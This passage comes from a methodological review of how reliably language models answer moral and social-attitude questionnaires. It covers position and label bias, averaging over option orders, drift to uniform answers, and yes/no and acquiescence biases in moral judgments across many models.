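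These regressions test whether a model judges cheating slightly more harshly in runs where its fairness score is slightly higher. If a model rated fairness as extremely relevant and condemned cheating in every run, its answers would be coherent, but the regression would find no relation because neither score varied. The results therefore do not show that GPT-4 and Claude are hypocrites in the ordinary sense, who endorse a value and then contradict it when judging concrete cases. To show that, researchers would have to compare the levels of the ratings, or test whether models or personas with higher fairness scores judge cheating more harshly.

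### Seventeen models under three changes to the questions

Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual. Instead of computing alpha, they measured how often a model's answer stays the same when the question is changed in a way that should not affect it. The measure comes from *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes it from alpha. Alpha and omega measure agreement between different questions, whereas this one measures agreement between versions of the same question.

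The 17 models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, with one billion parameters, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered the MFQ-30, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, one item at a time, in five runs at each model's default temperature. Jung and colleagues made three changes:

- They reworded every item with the help of GPT-5, and two researchers then corrected the new versions. "Whether or not someone was cruel", for example, became "Whether or not someone was brutal".
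- They listed the answer options in reverse order, with each option keeping its number.
- They ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:".

The table gives the share of unchanged answers, averaged over the 17 models from the published figures for each one.

| Change | MFQ-30 | Lowest and highest model on the MFQ-30 | Sexism | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.63 | 0.41–0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
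| Reversed options | 0.58 | 0.40–0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Changed punctuation | 0.88 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On the MFQ, reversing the options changed about four answers in ten, while changing the punctuation mark changed about one in ten. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 40% of its answers and Llama 3.1 70B kept 72%, but larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97% of its answers when the punctuation changed and only 47% when the options were reversed.

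Rewording changed almost as many MFQ answers as reversing the options, and more on the sexism scale. Jung and colleagues still call the models' reliability acceptable for rewording and low for reversed options, because they apply different standards. For reversed options, they expected a reliability close to 1, since earlier research suggests that the order hardly affects people. Rewording can change the meaning slightly, so for that test they compared the models with people. They recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. On the MFQ, all the models fell within the human range. But that range excluded only values that would be outliers among people, so a model could have fallen within it while being almost as inconsistent as the least consistent participant. The participants also answered both versions in one session, so some may have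 remembered their earlier answers, which would make people look more consistent than they are.

Some of the changed answers must be due to chance, because the models answered at their default temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its MFQ answers when only the punctuation changed and 62% when the options were reversed, so the reversal added little to the existing variation. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap between these two rates was 50 percentage points, which random variation cannot explain. Comparing two runs of the identical prompt would directly separate chance from the effects of changing the prompt, but the published tables do not include this comparison.

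The measure also counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5. If 42% of a model's answers changed by one point in random directions, a foundation score averaged over six items would typically change by about 0.26 points. If those answers all went up by one point, the score would rise by 0.42. Either change would be small compared with the gap of more than 2.5 points between GPT-4.1's care and authority scores in the study by Costa and colleagues. Larger changes to single answers could matter much more, so a study of moral profiles should also report the change in foundation scores.

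On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed but none when the options were reversed. A responder that always chose the same position in the list would do the same. Repeated runs with the original order would have made the model look perfectly reliable, so researchers need more than one kind of check.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether MFQ scores predict models' advice. They collected 227 everyday dilemmas, between 37 and 60 per foundation, from an existing dataset and from Reddit posts. In one, the question is whether an employee should keep quiet about an event because the boss has excluded some colleagues, and advice to keep quiet counted as support for authority. GPT-4o labelled which action each piece of advice favoured, and its labels matched those of human judges on 88% of a sample of 100. Across 16 models, the correlations between a foundation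 score and the matching advice were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations.

The small number of models is a larger problem here than random variation in the advice, as it was for the correlations with the sexism scale. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations over five runs, about 85% of the variance between models on authority, and 74% on fairness, reflects differences that persist across runs. Some of the dilemmas are also doubtful measures of their foundation. In one, confronting a friend about her body odour counts as support for purity. The result is a good reason not to predict a model's advice from its MFQ scores, but it does not show which of the two measures is at fault.

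### Statistics that suit the unit

The choice of statistic follows from what the researcher wants to describe.

| Object of the claim | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|
| One model under one prompt | Standard deviation of each foundation score over repeated runs |
| One model in general | Change in scores and answers under rewording, reversed options and other prompts |
| The personas that a model plays | Alpha and factor analysis across a stated sample of personas |
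| Differences between models | Alpha and factor analysis across a panel, and agreement between repeated runs on how the models rank |

Most published moral profiles describe how a single model answers in general, so the relevant evidence of reliability comes from repeated runs and alternate forms of the questionnaire. A researcher can also check the model's average rating on each of the six items behind a foundation score. If a model rates two authority items at 4 and the other four at 1, its average of 2 doesn't describe its answer to any of the items, even if that average is stable.

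For personas, the researcher has to keep differences between personas apart from the effects of wording. Suppose that, on a six-item scale, the personas differ with a variance of 0.5, the wording of the prompt shifts all answers with a variance of 0.25, and each item has a noise variance of 0.09. If every questionnaire uses one persona and one randomly chosen wording, alpha is 0.98, because it counts the effect of the wording as if it were a trait. Averaging over six items leaves a noise variance of 0.015. With *n* randomly chosen wordings per persona, the share of the variance that belongs to the personas is

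$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + (0.25 + 0.015)/n}$$

The reliability coefficient is 0.65 for a single wording and 0.90 for five. Serapio-García and colleagues have data that would allow such a calculation for personality questionnaires, because they paired each of their 50 self-descriptions with the same 25 combinations of instructions. Averaging over those combinations before calculating alpha would cancel any shift that affects all the self-descriptions equally.

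## Experiments that change the order and wording of answers

Averaging over several versions of a prompt can also remove position bias. The researcher asks the same question with the options in different orders, records the probability the model gives each answer, and averages these probabilities. This average is called the adjusted response.

### What averaging over orders removes

Suppose a question has *K* options and a model picks the option in position *k* with probability $q_k$, whatever that option says. Across all possible orders, each answer spends an equal share of the time in each position. The adjusted probability of any answer *a* is therefore

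$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k = \frac{1}{K}$$

A responder driven only by position thus becomes exactly uniform, however strong its preference was.

Shuffling works well for unordered options such as marital statuses, but most of the 720 possible orders of a six-point scale would look scrambled, so researchers usually just reverse the scale. Using both orders is enough to bring the average of a responder that chooses by position to the midpoint, though not to make its answers uniform. On the 0-to-5 scale of the MFQ-30, a responder that always picks the last option gives a 5 in the usual order and a 0 in the reversed one, which average 2.5. An indifferent responder, which gives each rating with a probability of one-sixth, also averages 2.5, so the two can be told apart only by looking at the answers in each order separately.

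| Responder | Usual order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the last option | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Indifferent between all ratings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always rates the item 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rates it 4 half of the time, otherwise picks the last option | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 |

The last responder's opinion is 4, but its average answer is 3.25. Averaging cancels the direction of the bias but leaves the answer too close to the midpoint.

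Researchers can reverse a numbered scale in two ways. Jung and colleagues listed the options in the opposite order but kept each option's number. Andersen and Dichas kept the numbers 1 to 6 in place and swapped the words, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement. Only the second method reveals whether a model favours a particular digit. Andersen and Dichas found two models that did. NorMistral-7B almost always replied "1" until they added the Norwegian word for "Answer:" to the end of the prompt, and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "5" to most items regardless of content. A model that always answered 5 would score 30 on every foundation with the usual numbering and 12 with the reversed numbering, for an average of 21.

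### Census questions and the drift to uniformity

The best-known use of adjusted responses is in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The researchers tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, using the 2019 edition of this yearly US Census Bureau survey. The questions covered subjects such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. The researchers labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability of each letter being the model's next word. They used every order of the options for questions with up to six answers, and up to 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders because of the cost.

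They measured how evenly a model spreads its answers by normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)}{\log K}$$

The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers are spread evenly across the options. With two options, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 and a 70/30 split 0.88.

When the answer options were in their original order, entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers across the options, depended on the model and hardly at all on the question. Larger models spread their answers more evenly. A given model spread its answers about as evenly on the question of whether someone had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no, as on the question about sex, where the population divides almost equally.

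Much of the difference between models came from a preference for the letter A. This preference was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A almost every time. GPT-2 would have seemed to represent mostly men or mostly women depending on which option came first. When the researchers moved the letters independently of the positions, the preference for A was usually stronger than the preference for the first option. Small models switched to "I" when that letter replaced B, perhaps because many English sentences begin with it. Using letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, weakened the label bias somewhat but made position bias considerably stronger.

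After adjustment, the base models, which are trained only to continue text, had a normalized entropy of about 1 on every question, regardless of size. Their apparent differences came almost entirely from the order and labels of the options. Because their answers changed with the order, the models were more like the responder that always picks the last option than the indifferent responder.

The answers of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, varied more from question to question, so a question's content had some influence. But their answers were generally more evenly spread than the census answers, and on average closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the United States population or of any single state. GPT-4 came closest to the census, though only 6 of its 25 answer distributions were closer to the census than to uniform.

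Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in the whole questionnaire, with their earlier answers included in the prompt. They trained a classifier to distinguish the completed questionnaires from real census records, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without randomized orders. The classifier could have relied on how often each answer occurred, so this is weaker evidence about how answers correlate than it may seem.

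### Why models seem to match evenly divided groups

The drift to uniformity also affects claims about whose opinions a model represents. Suppose one group's answers to a four-option question split 30/25/25/20 and another's split 70/10/10/10. A model with uniform answers would need to move 5% of its probability to match the first group and 45% to match the second. It will seem to represent the more evenly divided group better, even if it has no opinion on the question.

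Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in around 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, and around 2,300 from two international surveys. The more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better the models seemed to match it. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most evenly spread answers among income, political and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly spread answers among age and marital-status groups.

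Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a similar result with a newer model in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct to estimate the percentage distribution of answers to World Values Survey questions, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their real answers matched the estimates. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian answers are nearly uniform. The flat distribution here came from the model's own estimates and not from averaging over orders, but it had the same effect on the ranking.

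On the MFQ, averaging over both directions would likewise make a position-driven model look most like whichever population has the most middling scores.

### Whether newer models still drift to uniformity

The census result carries over to moral questionnaires only in part. A language model has no sex or health insurance, so without a persona it has no reason to prefer one answer, and a uniform response is sensible. This explains only part of the result, because the drift also appeared on opinion surveys. The census options are mostly unordered categories, while the MFQ uses an ordered scale on which a model can favour high ratings without settling on one number. The result also comes from 43 models that are now old, and the probability of the first word can differ from the answer a model gives when it writes freely.

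No published study appears to have repeated the full procedure on models released in 2025 or 2026. Later studies show that instruction-tuned models' answers can be far from evenly spread across the options when the order stays fixed. Liu and colleagues measured average entropies between 0.17 and 0.51 for the next-word probabilities of three such models on the World Values Survey, compared with 0.77 for people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer each opinion question 50 times as a given persona. All 50 answers were the same for 57% of the persona-question pairs.

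A concentrated answer of this kind could reflect a firm opinion or a firm preference for a position in the list. Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the wording of the questions from call to call, which brought the pooled answers 21% closer to those of Americans. But spreading answers more evenly over the options can bring a model much closer to people even if it uncovers no real opinions. For example, if people divide 10/25/30/25/10 over five options and a model always picks the fourth, 75% of the model's answers would have to change to match theirs. If the model instead picked all five options equally often, only 20% would have to change.

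The results on the Norwegian MFQ-30 are more favourable. With the usual numbering, Gemma 4 scored 34.7 on both care and fairness, on a scale from 6 to 36. Averaged over both directions, it still scored 33.0 and 33.3, far above the 21 that a position-driven responder would get, so position bias does not explain its high care score. Reversing the numbering did bring the models closer to people, however. Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 2.80, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 8.98 to 4.42. Andersen and Dichas ran each direction once and say they cannot tell which is closer to the model's real profile. Averaging also cancels position bias only if the bias is equally strong in both directions. It would not remove a preference for particular words, such as "extremely relevant", which would raise the scores in both directions.

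Smaller models remain more sensitive. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale changed the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a model with under four billion parameters, by about 20% of the scale's length, which would be one point on the MFQ-30. Larger models' answers also changed when Jung and colleagues reversed the options on that questionnaire.

Researchers can't correct for position bias with a fixed adjustment, because studies disagree about its direction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that calibration methods need the probability of each option, which companies rarely reveal for the models they host. For those models, it considers repeating each question with the answers in different orders the only workable remedy.

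### Tests of yes-saying

Reversing the scale does not remove yes-saying, so researchers have to change the question. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 176 survey questions with two options and reworded each one to ask for agreement with the first option. For example, they replaced a choice between "more united" and "more divided" with "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?". People tend to choose an option more often when a question invites them to agree with it.

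Six of the nine models did so too, by 2 to 19 percentage points. Llama 2 13B moved 12 points the other way, and two models showed no clear change. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested changes that do not affect people's answers, such as misspelled words. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option 6 points more often when invited to agree, but 12 to 29 points less often under three kinds of misspelling. The 6-point effect is therefore weak evidence of yes-saying, because misspellings shift the model's answers by more than that.

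Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, criticized the phrase "wouldn't you agree" as ambiguous and ran a much larger test, with more than 37,000 question variations and five models. All the texts were legal documents in English, German or Polish, and the tasks included judging whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral version offered a choice such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

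In English, all five models chose the negative answer more often when they had to say yes or no. GPT-4o picked the second option for 37% of the texts in the neutral version but answered "no" for 63% in the yes-or-no version. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

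The counts for the questions about disagreement do not fit this conclusion well. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to these questions with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" means accepting the first option, so a consistent model would say "no" as often as it had chosen the first option. All five models said it less often. The neutral version is also a doubtful baseline because it always listed the same option first, so position bias could have affected its results too.

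One can instead compare the answers to the agreement and disagreement questions. A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of the two questions for each text, so its "no" answers across both should total 3,394, the number of English texts.

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total | Double yes minus double no, as a share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 | 26% |
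| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 | −2% |

In this comparison, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o is nearly balanced. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" could explain part of the imbalance for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, but not for Mistral Small or Llama 3.3, where it would have produced too many "no" answers. The direction of the bias found in the same data can therefore reverse depending on the baseline.

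Other studies also find biases in both directions, as Meyer and colleagues did on personality questionnaires. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no" on logic questions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 45 models on everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Adding "right?" to a suggestion changed models' endorsement rates by between −32 and +32 percentage points, and newer models resisted more. That test measures deference to a user's apparent opinion, whereas the MFQ does not express a user's opinion.

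### Verdict, word and position in moral judgments

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on moral questions. A "yes" affirms the question, uses a particular word and occupies a particular place in the list of options, and a model may favour any of these. Huang separated them using 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, tested with different amounts of reasoning for a total of 23 configurations, gave 1.35 million answers.

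Each dilemma came with a question about whether the model approved of an action and another about whether it opposed it. The bias is

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose?}) - 1$$

which is 0 for a consistent model, 1 for one that always says "yes" and −1 for one that always says "no". Huang measured it with "yes" listed first ($d_{yf}$) and with "no" listed first ($d_{nf}$), and split it into two parts:

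$$b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf}), \qquad b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" listed first. It said "yes" only about 5% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word accounted for −0.70 of this bias and the position for −0.21, although the estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned.

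Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, and varied which letter stood for which, to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no clear preference for affirming, so its "no" answers had not expressed a tendency to reject. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 in the ordinary yes/no test, but favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 with neutral letters. This preference may not have appeared in the ordinary test because the model also tended to avoid the word "yes", which would cancel it out.

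Every configuration had at least one bias distinguishable from zero, and newer models were not consistently less biased. Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, while the result on the ordinary test stayed at about −0.08.

This preference is the closest to what psychologists call acquiescence. Neither kind of scale reversal would remove it, because the model could identify the affirmative answer whatever its position or label.

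The same models nevertheless gave fairly stable judgments when they rated the actions instead of answering yes or no. Huang asked how acceptable each of two opposing courses of action was, using 24 versions of the question that differed in wording, scale length and scale direction. Huang defined a model's stance as its average rating of one course minus its average rating of the other, which gives a value from −1 to 1. Estimates of stance typically varied by 0.14 between versions. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance.

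In another check, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and separate models classified them. The median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87 across dilemmas. A preference for a particular word or position is unlikely to explain this agreement, since the free answers had no printed options.

The result suggests that models respond to the content of moral questions, but it does not validate raw MFQ scores. Subtracting the rating of the opposite course of action cancels any general tendency to give high ratings, much as reverse-keyed items do, but the MFQ has no opposites to subtract. The dilemmas are also well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. A stable ranking of the 18 dilemmas common to all configurations describes the profile of one model and is not evidence of factor structure.

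Huang also found that bias has its largest effect where a model is undecided. For a stance θ, he models the probability of choosing one side as

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where *m* is the strength of the bias, *s* is how gradually the answer changes with the stance, and the sign depends on which way the question pulls. If both *m* and *s* are 0.3, the two forms of a question differ by 46 percentage points at a stance of 0 and by only 10 at a stance of 0.9.

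If MFQ ratings followed a similar curve, a small bias would move an authority rating about 1.7 times as much as a care rating, given the averages in Costa and colleagues' panel. Differences in bias between models would then create about three times as much covariance among authority items as among care items. This pattern could look like a binding factor even if all the models held the same moral views.

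### What correction does to the factors

Correcting for answer position can remove the factor structure but leave a moral profile. Suppose all models share the same opinion on each item, but each model adds its own constant to every rating when the answers are in the usual order and subtracts it when they are reversed. The usual order alone produces a general factor. Averaging the two orders cancels the constant and recovers the shared opinions, such as high care and low authority. The models then differ only by noise, so the general factor disappears.

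Correction can also create a factor. Suppose model *i* answers by content with probability $w_i$ and otherwise picks by position, and all models hold the same opinion $\mu_j$ on item *j*. With the midpoint of the scale at *m*, the average over both orders is

$$\bar x_{ij} = m + w_i(\mu_j - m)$$

The adjustment has turned differences in position bias into differences in firmness. Apart from noise and yes-saying, the result is the responder with shared opinions and varying firmness. The table shows two models that share the average opinions in Costa and colleagues' panel (4.11 on care and 2.55 on authority) and pick the last option whenever they ignore the content.

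| Share of answers based on content | Care, usual order | Care, reversed | Care, average | Authority, usual order | Authority, reversed | Authority, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.20 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 2.80 | 2.30 | 2.55 |
| 30% | 4.73 | 1.23 | 2.98 | 4.27 | 0.77 | 2.52 |

In the usual order, the two models differ mainly on authority. After averaging, they agree on authority but differ by almost a point on care. If half of a panel resembled one model and half the other, and every item had an additional unrelated variance of 0.2, authority items would correlate at 0.73 before averaging and at about zero afterwards. Care items would correlate at 0.26 before averaging and 0.54 afterwards, which would give a six-item care scale an alpha of 0.87. The same panel would therefore show an authority factor in the raw data and a care factor in the averaged data, even though its members'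 opinions had not changed.

Researchers can detect this problem by keeping the answers from each order and comparing them. In the example, the usual and reversed ratings differ by 0.5 points on every item for the first model and by 3.5 for the second. If the corrected care scores are lower in models with larger gaps, unequal shrinkage is a likely cause. However, a small gap does not rule out shrinkage, because a model that often picks a middle position will have scores close to the midpoint in both orders. An attention check in both directions, like the one Qwen3-8B failed only when the numbering was reversed, would help identify such models. Researchers could then repeat the factor analysis without them.
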